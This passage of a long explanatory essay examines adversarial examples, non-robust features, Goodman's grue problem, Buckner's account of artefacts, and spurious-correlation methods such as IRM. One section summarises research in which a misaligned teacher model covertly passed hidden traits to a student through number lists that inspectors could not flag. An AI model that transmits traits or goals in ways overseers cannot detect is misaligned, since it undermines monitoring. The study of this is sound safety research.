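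Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable. When they applied adversarial training, superposition fell. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they couldn't directly set the amount of superposition, so they relied on indirect signs. Robust versions were easier to break down into separate features, and in the last stage of the network, PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that their evidence can't establish how much it contributes in real networks.

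Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In small networks, they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between feature directions, and PGD found attacks close to it. They also showed that correlations in the data influence how a network arranges its features. As the arrangements in separately trained networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

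Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain combinations of features that are useful in their own right, so a second network with a similar arrangement of features could learn from them. This would explain the mislabelling experiment, which at first seems to contradict the account because it's unclear why a second network should learn anything from an attack that merely exploits crowding inside the first.

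In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine the two theories. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, which he designated as non-robust. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly those 70, which left fewer features to store and so reduced superposition. This result was nearly inevitable, because the strong features were 30 times larger than the faint ones and the attack was easily large enough to swamp the faint ones. The networks were also trained to reconstruct their inputs, not classify them, so no feature was "useful" in the original sense of predicting a label. The experiment shows that the theories are compatible, but not that real classifiers behave this way.

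### What "bug" means in each case

Nakkiran, like Crawford and colleagues, uses "bug" to mean a quirk of one trained network that other networks don't share. By that definition, the pneumonia detector's use of the hospital as evidence would not be a bug, because any capable network trained on the same pooled X-rays would probably learn the same pattern. The definition is precise and useful to engineers, but it excludes many of the patterns they most want to remove.

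Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for a pattern that belongs to the data and helps on new examples from the same source. They show that non-robust features are predictive, but say little about whether a model is right to use them. They conclude that anyone who wants robust and understandable models has to build human preferences into training, which would hardly be necessary if every predictive pattern were acceptable. Li and colleagues define a "real" feature more strictly, but their definition also concerns what learning methods can use.

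Superposition falls between a quirk of a particular network and a property of the data. Storing many features in a limited space makes a network more capable, but it also makes the features interfere with each other. This interference can cause the network to classify an image as a cat when the attacker has added nothing typical of cats. That resembles a malfunction, but similar networks trained on similar data share it, and Gorton and Lewis expect that removing the interference would sacrifice some of the network's capacity.

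Departure from human judgement is the oldest of these meanings, because it is part of the definition of an adversarial example. The altered picture still shows a dog, so "cat" is a mistake whether the cause is overfitting, a predictive pattern or interference. Human judgement is much less decisive for unaltered images, where the same non-robust features usually lead to the correct label in a way nobody understands. However, *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead even without an attacker.

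*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images. Networks that learned only from the altered images reached 59% accuracy on a nine-class set of tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, where chance is 50%. Adversarial training, which discourages networks from using nonrobust features, lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 89% to 76%. But on blurred or otherwise degraded slides, the adversarially trained network reached 46%, compared with 25% for the network trained without it.

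The ordinary network found patterns that predict the diagnosis and made fewer errors on clean slides because of them, so none of this shows that it malfunctioned. Mouton and colleagues think the decision to keep such features depends on where the model will be used, and that doctors have reason to distrust a diagnosis based on patterns they can't interpret. They add that nobody yet knows whether doctors would give up the extra accuracy for a model they could check.

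## Must a legitimate feature be one that people could recognise?

Many researchers hold that a model may rely on a pattern only if people could recognise it. Doctors apply the same test when they distrust a diagnosis they can't interpret. Some researchers also want the model to reach its answers by human-like steps. Bell and Wang point out that this stricter test is hard to apply without a settled account of the steps people take. Until psychologists have one, almost any function could be accepted as human-like or dismissed as spurious.

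There is a good argument for the more modest test. Many rules fit the same examples, so we need some other reason to prefer one. Human concepts have a long record of working in varied conditions, while the only evidence for a pattern that only a network detects may be its score on held-out data. People can also check a pattern they recognise. A radiologist who knows that a detector relies on white patches can say which patches are fluid and which are ribs, and can guess which patients it will misdiagnose. Nobody can check thousands of faint differences between pixels in this way.

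Recognition is clearly not enough to make a feature legitimate. People can easily see and name the metal token in the chest X-rays and the surgical ink around a mole, but neither is a legitimate feature. The open questions are whether recognition is necessary, and how much help people can have and still count as able to recognise a feature.

### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that the predictions we draw from evidence depend on the concepts we use to describe it. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time $t$, and all were green. Goodman defines a thing as "grue" if it is examined before $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore both green and grue. These observations support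 "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after $t$ will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out because its definition mentions a time, since whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a language starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before $t$ and blue, or not so examined and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not so examined and bleen", and could object to "green" for the same reason. The two languages are exactly symmetrical, so neither grammar nor meaning shows which word to use for predictions.

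Nakkiran's contrived feature, which reverses just outside the data distribution, has the same structure as "grue", with the edge of the distribution in place of time $t$. A held-out test can't reveal the reversal, just as examining emeralds before $t$ can't show whether they are green or grue.

Goodman's own solution relied on past practice. People have used "green", and other words that apply to the same things, in far more predictions than "grue", and he called this advantage entrenchment. When two hypotheses conflict but have equally good records, the one with the better-entrenched word overrides the other. Goodman called a hypothesis projectible if some evidence supports it, none contradicts it, unexamined cases remain, and every conflicting hypothesis is overridden.

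A feature that only a machine detects lacks what Goodman calls entrenchment, a history of use in people's predictions, so it loses any direct conflict with a familiar concept. If it predicts something about which people have no established view, it has no entrenched rival. But it still has grue-like variants, which match it on all the data so far and reverse later, and these aren't entrenched either. Goodman calls a hypothesis in this situation "nonprojectible", meaning that the evidence favours neither it nor its rival. The new feature might inherit entrenchment from a related concept, or acquire it as people use it successfully, so his theory doesn't permanently rule out new features.

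Entrenchment also offers little reassurance about the old categories. For Goodman, categories are right because they have become entrenched, so a different history could have made other categories right. Some philosophers doubt that entrenchment solves the problem even as Goodman posed it. Kahane (1965) argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that it does not.

### A sense of similarity shaped by evolution

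In "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine tried to explain why familiar concepts work. He argued that people are born with a sense of which things resemble each other, and that this sense matches the regularities of nature well enough for everyday predictions, presumably because natural selection shaped it. Grouping green things together helped our ancestors survive more often than grouping grue things would have. Quine's account gives us some reason to trust a feature because it seems natural to us, which Goodman's appeal to past word use could not.

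The reason is strongest for things our ancestors had to deal with, such as fruit, faces and predators. It is weaker for tissue slides, because natural selection never acted on our ability to compare them. Quine also thought that people outgrow their inborn sense of similarity. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes a move away from the "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" towards standards that come from scientific theory. For example, biologists group whales with cows even though whales look like fish.

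The philosopher Cameron Buckner applied Quine's view of our natural concepts to neural networks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He points out that Quine defended them as a useful starting point but never showed that other concepts couldn't support predictions equally well. Networks may offer science a different starting point, less limited by human eyesight and evolutionary history. If their unfamiliar features allowed better prediction and control, a follower of Quine would have reason to adopt them. But explanations based on those features would never make anyone feel they had understood.

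### Neither signal nor noise

Buckner also suggested that some non-robust features might be artefacts, which are systematic, repeatable patterns produced when an instrument or a processing method interacts with the world. He thought both sides in the debate over adversarial examples had overlooked this possibility. One side took non-robust features to be noise, and the other took them to be real patterns in the data.

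The Doppler effect is his simplest example. When a train passes with its horn sounding, someone beside the track hears the pitch fall. If sound travels at 340 metres per second, a 400-hertz horn on a train moving at 30 metres per second is heard at about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 as it leaves. Someone who understands the effect can use the change in pitch to work out the train's speed, while a naive listener may conclude that the horn has changed its note. Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in much the same way to measure how fast a storm is moving.

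His other main example, the Gibbs phenomenon, is closer to machine learning. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies, which is called a Fourier series. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum of the first $n$ waves is

$$S_n(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin((2k-1)x)}{2k-1}.$$

Near each jump, the sum rises above 1 before settling. With five waves, it peaks at about 1.182, at a distance of 0.314 from the jump. With 125 waves, the peak is only 0.013 from the jump but still about 1.179 high. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot is therefore a very good guide to the jump's location, but using it to estimate the signal's height gives an error of almost 18%.

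Whether to use the overshoot depends on the task. In Buckner's illustration, someone who analyses a heart recording to time the beats may benefit from the overshoot because it accentuates sudden changes, but someone who reads the voltage from the same processed signal to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

This leads Buckner to admit that "artefact" is hard to define. If the word means any pattern created by an interaction between a method and the world, it covers useful patterns as well as harmful ones. If it means an unwanted pattern, the same overshoot is an artefact for the pacemaker but not for the heartbeat. He also notes that photographers usually treat lens flares as artefacts, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film, in which one fan counted 721. On the second definition, calling a feature an artefact gives no independent reason to reject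 it, because someone must already have decided that it is unwanted. The first definition is more useful here because it concerns a pattern's origin, which people can investigate before they decide what to do with the pattern.

### Buckner's three cuts

Buckner proposes sorting features in three steps. Researchers first separate the features that predict reliably from those that don't, using standard methods such as held-out tests. They then separate the predictive features that people can understand from those they can't. Finally, they divide the features people can't understand into artefacts and real patterns in the data that only a non-human observer can detect. He would treat the artefacts with more suspicion until someone has explained how they arise.

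The last category has examples in nature. Many birds have four types of colour-detecting cell where most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us may have striking contrasts for a potential mate. Those contrasts exist whether or not people can see them, and a biologist who ignored them might fail to explain the birds' behaviour.

The order of the steps is less convincing. Buckner looks for artefacts only among the features that people can't understand, but most of his examples, such as the horn's falling pitch and lens flare, are easy to perceive. He also equates "robust" with "understandable to people", although some non-robust features seem to be fragments of visible patterns, such as a whisker. It would be safer to ask where a predictive feature comes from, whether or not people recognise it.

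Buckner recommends triangulation, which he takes from sociology. Sociologists often have no fully reliable method, so they study the same question with several imperfect methods and trust an answer more if more than one method produces it. Machine-learning researchers could likewise train many kinds of model on the same data and see which features recur. A feature that appears only with one design or setting is more likely to be an artefact of it. Engineers traced the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images to one such setting, the step size of an operation that enlarges the image, and could then reduce them. But until researchers know which settings produce which features, they can't be sure which settings to vary.

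Li and colleagues triangulated by comparing four training methods, and Crawford and colleagues did so by using extra networks. Triangulation is good at catching the peculiarities of a learner but much worse at catching those of a dataset. If many networks trained on the pooled chest X-rays all relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, their agreement would make the hospital look like a sound basis for diagnosis.

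Buckner also suggests intervening on a feature to see whether the thing it predicts changes. On sunny days, the flickering light in a German forest where he cycled reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmering shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but removing it with medication would not have changed the trees. He doesn't require every feature to pass this test, since some sciences may manage with features that nobody can manipulate.

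### How differently do people and networks see?

The evidence is mixed on whether people and networks recognise images in clearly different ways, which makes a test based on recognition harder to apply. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, showed people pictures that look like nonsense but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. They asked which of two labels a machine would choose, the network's own or one taken at random from the other pictures. People picked the network's label about three-quarters of the time. Buckner reports their interpretation that networks may capture human judgements of similarity quite well but never learned to distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is, whereas people know that a cloud can look like a dog without being one.

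That result depended on the choices offered. In *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us about Human Vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran five further experiments. They found that agreement between people and machines was much weaker and more variable, and absent for some well-known ways of making the images. It is also easier to guess a machine's answer from a short list than to recognise the features the machine used.

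In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial attacks affect people. They altered pictures to fool a group of networks, flashed them for less than a tenth of a second, and found that people made more mistakes in the direction the attack intended. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and asked, for example, which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat when neither showed one. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. People evidently respond a little to some patterns that they couldn't point to or describe, so whether a feature is recognisable is a matter of degree.

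The best-known difference between people and networks concerns patterns that anyone can see. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network. Training the same network on photographs repainted in the styles of various artists, which made texture unreliable, raised the figure to 81%.

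Later models have largely closed this gap. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported 87% for a very large network in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) reported 99% for Imagen, an image generator that they had adapted to classify pictures. So learning from images does not inevitably produce a texture bias. People can recognise texture too, since they know what an elephant's skin looks like, but they give it less weight than shape. Every network in the experiment would therefore have passed a test based only on whether people could recognise a feature.

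A stricter test, that a model should weigh features as people do, would have to specify which people. Bell and Wang note that most psychological research has used participants from rich Western societies, and that important findings about visual perception differed substantially elsewhere. Even people with similar backgrounds disagree. In 2015, some people saw the dress in a widely shared photograph as blue and others saw it as gold. Buckner explains that the color they saw depended on the lighting their visual systems assumed. People can also agree and all be wrong, as in many optical illusions. Developers often build medical models in the hope of catching what doctors miss.

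### Sex differences in the retina

Ophthalmologists have examined photographs of the back of the eye for generations without noticing that the images show a patient's sex. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 when tested on people whose photographs were not used in training, and estimated age with an average error of about three and a quarter years.

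Later work makes it unlikely that a quirk of the dataset fully explains how a network can predict sex from retinal photographs. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning*, trained a model on photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and also tested it on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, so most, but not all, of what it had learned transferred.

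In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which differences such a network used. They trained one to identify sex from photographs of the eye and studied images that highlighted the regions it relied on. From these they formed 14 hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ. Nine held up on a second set of photographs, and five of those held up again on a third. For instance, male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The researchers taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors identified sex no better than chance or a group of non-experts, but afterwards they improved markedly.

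This case counts against any test based on what people recognise now. The feature was there before anyone knew of it, and the test would have rejected it on the day Poplin and colleagues published. Defenders can reply that people could always have recognised it with enough help, but that leaves the test with little force, because nobody can tell in advance which of a network's patterns people will eventually learn to see. Doctors may also learn only part of the pattern. The five differences hold on average, and nothing shows that they account for all of the network's accuracy.

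Protein-structure prediction won acceptance without any such translation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the chain. Buckner reports that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition, in 2018. In 2020 a redesigned version nearly matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements on most of the proteins in the contest. Buckner speculated that such systems might depend on patterns spread along the whole chain, comparable to non-robust features. That may overstate how alien the systems are. AlphaFold drew heavily on a clue biologists already understood, that two positions that tend to mutate together across related species are often in contact in the folded protein.

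Scientists accepted the predictions because they could compare them with independently measured shapes, which the organisers withheld from competitors until the entries were in. Researchers could check the retinal networks in a similar way, because each patient's sex was on record. Where independent answers are available for the cases that matter, people can come to trust a feature without recognising it. Recognition matters more where the answers are late, expensive or unreliable, as the pneumonia detector's labels were.

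### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

The best recent case for distrusting unrecognisable patterns comes from language models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told one copy of a model that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of random numbers and discarded any output that wasn't purely numbers in the right format. They then trained another copy of the original model on the remaining lists. This second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

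Nobody could see any sign of owls in the numbers, and another language model asked to look for the trait couldn't find it either. The student didn't acquire the trait just by reading the lists in its prompt. More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers made a teacher misaligned and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but students trained on those lists still sometimes gave violent or antisocial answers to ordinary questions.

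The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain why. Suppose both start with the same parameters $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher a small distance to $\theta_0+\Delta$. For any input $x$, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by roughly $J(x)\Delta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction $J(x)^{\top}J(x)\Delta$. The part of this movement along the teacher's own change is proportional to

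$$\Delta^{\top}J(x)^{\top}J(x)\Delta=\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J(x)$, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers a single small step, so it doesn't prove that a fully trained student will prefer owls, but the experiments fit it well. In one, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy by imitating a teacher's extra outputs, which had no connection to the digits, on images of pure noise. This worked only if the network shared the teacher's starting parameters.

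In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced the effect in language models to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different next words or numbers. Ignoring these places during training mostly removed the effect, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually did too.

A rule against unrecognisable features would have excluded the owl pattern in the numbers, but it would also have rejected the retinal differences. Buckner's account separates the two cases better. The pattern in the numbers is systematic and repeatable, and it carries real information about the teacher, but it depends on the particular parameters that teacher and student share. Triangulation would reveal this dependence, because a model from another family learns little or nothing from the same lists. By contrast, many different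 networks can identify sex from the retina, and trained doctors can too, to a degree.

### Do capable learners find the same concepts?

Whether people could recognise a feature would be a better guide to its legitimacy if every capable learner, human or artificial, eventually arrived at much the same concepts. An unrecognisable feature would then be either a mistake or something people would eventually discover. Some evidence suggests that people do converge in this way. Slater and Borghini's *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who was struck that hill people in New Guinea recognised "exactly the same entities of nature as a western scientist" when they named species. Agreement between such different observers suggests that they discovered the species rather than invented them.

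John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has extended the idea to machines. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he argues that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to anything far away. Predicting what a tank of gas will do, for example, requires its temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule. If the world allows only a few such summaries, very different minds should all learn them. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed Wentworth's research programme in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* and concluded that the theorems fell short of proving the main claims and that there had been few experiments.

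Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared vision models with language models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave pictures to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models, then checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. Agreement rose as the models became more capable, and Huh and colleagues suggested that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. But the highest score between vision and language was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

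Part of the apparent convergence came from the way similarity was measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can score as more similar just because they are larger. When the researchers corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Models still tended to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

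This agreement is real but limited, and it is mostly between machines that learned from human photographs and writing. It supports the idea that a cat is a natural category for many kinds of learner. It gives much less reason to think that everything a network finds in a tissue slide will match something a pathologist could name, or that whatever doesn't match is a mistake.

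## Does failure on unfamiliar data show that a correlation was a defect?

Developers can test a correlation on unfamiliar data without relying on what people can recognise. On this view, a legitimate feature stays correlated with the answer when conditions change, and a defect does not. This was the most common reason for calling a correlation spurious in the papers that Bell and Wang surveyed. The test is also convenient, because developers can measure accuracy on new data without first working out which features a network uses.

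The usual example is a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show sand, so the network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then mislabels a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce its definition of a spurious correlation as one that people don't expect to stay the same.

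Whether a correlation will hold in new data depends partly on where it came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that people introduce when they collect data. If a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of one animal, that correlation will probably disappear when someone else takes the pictures. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so a farmer's photos will continue to show them there. A network that relies on grass is good enough for a farmer counting cows in a field, but not for a car that has to stop for a cow on the road.

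### Relations that hold in every environment

Developers normally shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys useful evidence. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, the difference suggests that the link is unstable, and pooling the photographs hides that difference. They therefore keep the data in separate environments, which may be different places, times, hospitals or instruments.

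Let $R^e(f)$ be the risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$. The aim is to keep the highest risk in any environment as low as possible:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every environment that matters, but the developer has data from only a few training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into an answer. It then solves

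$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

Under this constraint, the same classifier must be optimal for those features in every training environment. If the best way to interpret a feature differs between environments, $\Phi$ has to discard it.

Solving the problem exactly is hard because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation that fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty:

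$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The gradient measures how much the developer could reduce the risk in one environment by slightly rescaling the model's output. It is zero when no such adjustment would help. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to invariance and less to accuracy.

### Coloured digits

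Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label for a random 25% of images, so shape matched the final label 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

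If the training environments are equally large, a rule that uses only colour is right $(80\%+90\%)/2=85\%$ of the time in training, and a rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. Combining them is no more accurate than using colour alone, because colour is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. Ordinary training should therefore favour colour. Whether favouring colour was a mistake depends on the test set.

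| Data | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments, average | 85% | 75% |
| Test set where colour matches the label 10% of the time | 10% | 75% |
| Test set where colour matches the label 90% of the time | 90% | 75% |

Arjovsky and colleagues used the test set in the middle row. A network trained the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data, slightly more than colour alone allows, presumably because it had memorised some images. Its test accuracy was 17.1%. A network trained with IRM reached 70.8% on the training data and 66.9% on the test set, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw the digits only in grey.

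The method can detect the problem from the two training environments alone. In one environment, 80% of red digits have the label 1, and in the other, 90% do. The best guess for a red digit is the same in both, but the appropriate confidence differs, so no single way of predicting from colour is best in both. Predictions from shape warrant 75% confidence in both environments.

On the test set in the bottom row, the colour rule would have looked excellent, and replacing it with shape would have lowered the score by 15 percentage points. The training data and the learned rule are the same in both cases, and only the test set differs.

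Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also ran versions of the problem in which colour, rather than the digit, has the steady relation to the label. A method designed to find invariance should keep colour and discard shape in these cases, which is the opposite of what most people would want from a digit classifier. The practical form of IRM failed most visibly here, so it can't be relied on to find invariance even where it exists.

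The shape rule can also fail. Shape disagrees with the label on 25% of the original images, so the rule would score 0% on a test set made up of only those images. Anyone can build such a test set for any feature that predicts the label imperfectly, and even a perfect predictor will fail if people change what the labels mean. Since every learned correlation fails under some distribution, failure alone can't distinguish defects from legitimate features. The criterion also has to specify the changes under which a legitimate feature should still predict the label.

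### Which changes belong on the list?

One option is to test models on changes that have already happened, such as the move from one hospital's X-rays to another's. Nobody designed these natural shifts to support a conclusion, and they resemble the conditions that models will meet in use. But people still choose which collections to compare, and a natural shift may leave the troublesome correlation intact. If the technicians at a third hospital placed their metal tokens as Mount Sinai's did, testing on its images would not reveal that a detector relied on the token.

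Arjovsky and colleagues instead start with every possible condition, including "environments where we switch off the Sun", and then restrict the set to what they call valid interventions. These may change almost anything, but they must preserve how the label depends, on average, on its direct causes and keep the label's random variation within a finite range. In the coloured digits, whose labels derive from shape, any change to the colouring is valid, but the change that would stop shape from predicting the label isn't. This is a principled way to choose the conditions, but it requires already knowing what causes the label.

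A developer who knows where a model will be used can list just the conditions expected there. Suppose colour matches the label 90% of the time in normal conditions and 10% of the time in reversed conditions, and a share $\pi$ of future images come from reversed conditions. The colour rule's expected accuracy is

$$0.9(1-\pi)+0.1\pi=0.9-0.8\pi,$$

which is above 75% as long as $\pi$ is below 18.75%. So colour is the better choice on average unless reversed conditions account for nearly a fifth of the images. A developer who cares about the worst case would choose shape however rare those conditions are, because the colour rule's worst score is 10% and the shape rule's is 75%.

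With $\pi$ at 10%, the colour rule averages 82% accuracy, which may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs. But if the reversed images all came from one clinic, its patients would have good reason to prefer the rule with the lower average. The data don't determine whether to judge a rule by its average accuracy or by its accuracy on the reversed images.

The worst case also depends on which environments people include. In the coloured-digit experiments described in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), several methods scored well when colour had its usual relation to the label and badly when the relation was reversed. Adding another environment with the usual relation left a large gap between worst and typical accuracy, while adding one with the reversed relation made the gap much smaller.

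Two commentators in the *Distill* debate argued that adversarial examples are just one kind of distribution shift, in which an attacker searches for the most damaging change to an image. Models rely on superficial patterns that can stop working when the data change. The commentators cited networks trained on ImageNet pictures stripped of everything but the finest detail. The pictures looked plain grey to people, but the networks still reached 50% accuracy across 1,000 classes.

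The same commentators pointed out that protecting a network against one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. In one comparison, adversarial training, which protects against tiny pixel changes, reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Whether a network looks robust may therefore depend on which changes it is tested on. The MIT group agreed that researchers should study a much wider set of changes.

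### Equal scores and unequal failures

A failure on new data may have more to do with the particular trained model than with the data it learned from. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same risk on the training distribution. Suppose nobody had flipped any of the digit labels, and colour had matched the label in every training image. A network could then have scored 100% in training using either shape or colour, and something as arbitrary as the random seed could have decided which one it used. On a test set where colour matched the label 10% of the time, a copy of the network that used shape might have scored 100%, and a copy that used colour 10%.

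Comparing retrained copies of a model therefore helps to diagnose a failure. If every copy fails to the same degree, the unwanted rule probably improves accuracy on the training data, and removing it will lower accuracy on familiar data. In the original coloured digits, removing the rule lowers it from 85% to 75%. If only some copies fail, the same training procedure can already produce a model that passes with no loss of accuracy on familiar data, and the developer needs only a reason to choose that model over the others.

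D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test to look for differences between copies. Stratified tests compare accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Shifted tests measure average accuracy after a specific change in the data, such as added noise or a new instrument. Contrastive tests alter a single input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. They can reveal faults that an average would hide, but they depend most explicitly on someone's view of which alterations shouldn't matter.

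### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Researchers use benchmarks, which are shared datasets with agreed scoring rules, to compare methods for making models robust. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, tested fourteen algorithms on seven benchmarks in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). These benchmarks measure domain generalisation, or how well models work on data from new sources. After careful tuning, ordinary training did about as well on average as the specialised methods.

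They also stressed that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Such a rule is difficult to find for the coloured digits, because a developer who picks the settings with the best accuracy in the training environments will favour colour, while one who picks them by accuracy in the test environment has already used the data that was supposed to be unfamiliar.

Specialised methods seem to help more when the correlation reverses sharply. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes medical prediction tasks with planted spurious correlations. The methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the planted correlation was so strong that ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without the planted correlation.

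*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of this kind, made from computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In its easiest version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training environment and 87% in the other appeared in a desert. At test, all the bulldogs appeared on bare dirt, which had been the usual background for labradors in training. Across six versions, a small network averaged 63.1% accuracy with ordinary training, 60.6% with IRM and 71.9% with the best method. Lynch and colleagues don't consider every use of the background harmful, since people use context too, but they object when the background alone is enough to make a model predict a dog that isn't there.

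A method that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark: ordinary training should do worse on some groups of examples than on others, different methods should get different scores, and methods should rank similarly on benchmarks of similar difficulty.

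By difficulty they mean difficulty that comes from the spurious correlation, which they measure as

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\,M_{RW})}{P(Y\mid X,\,M_{ERM})}.$$

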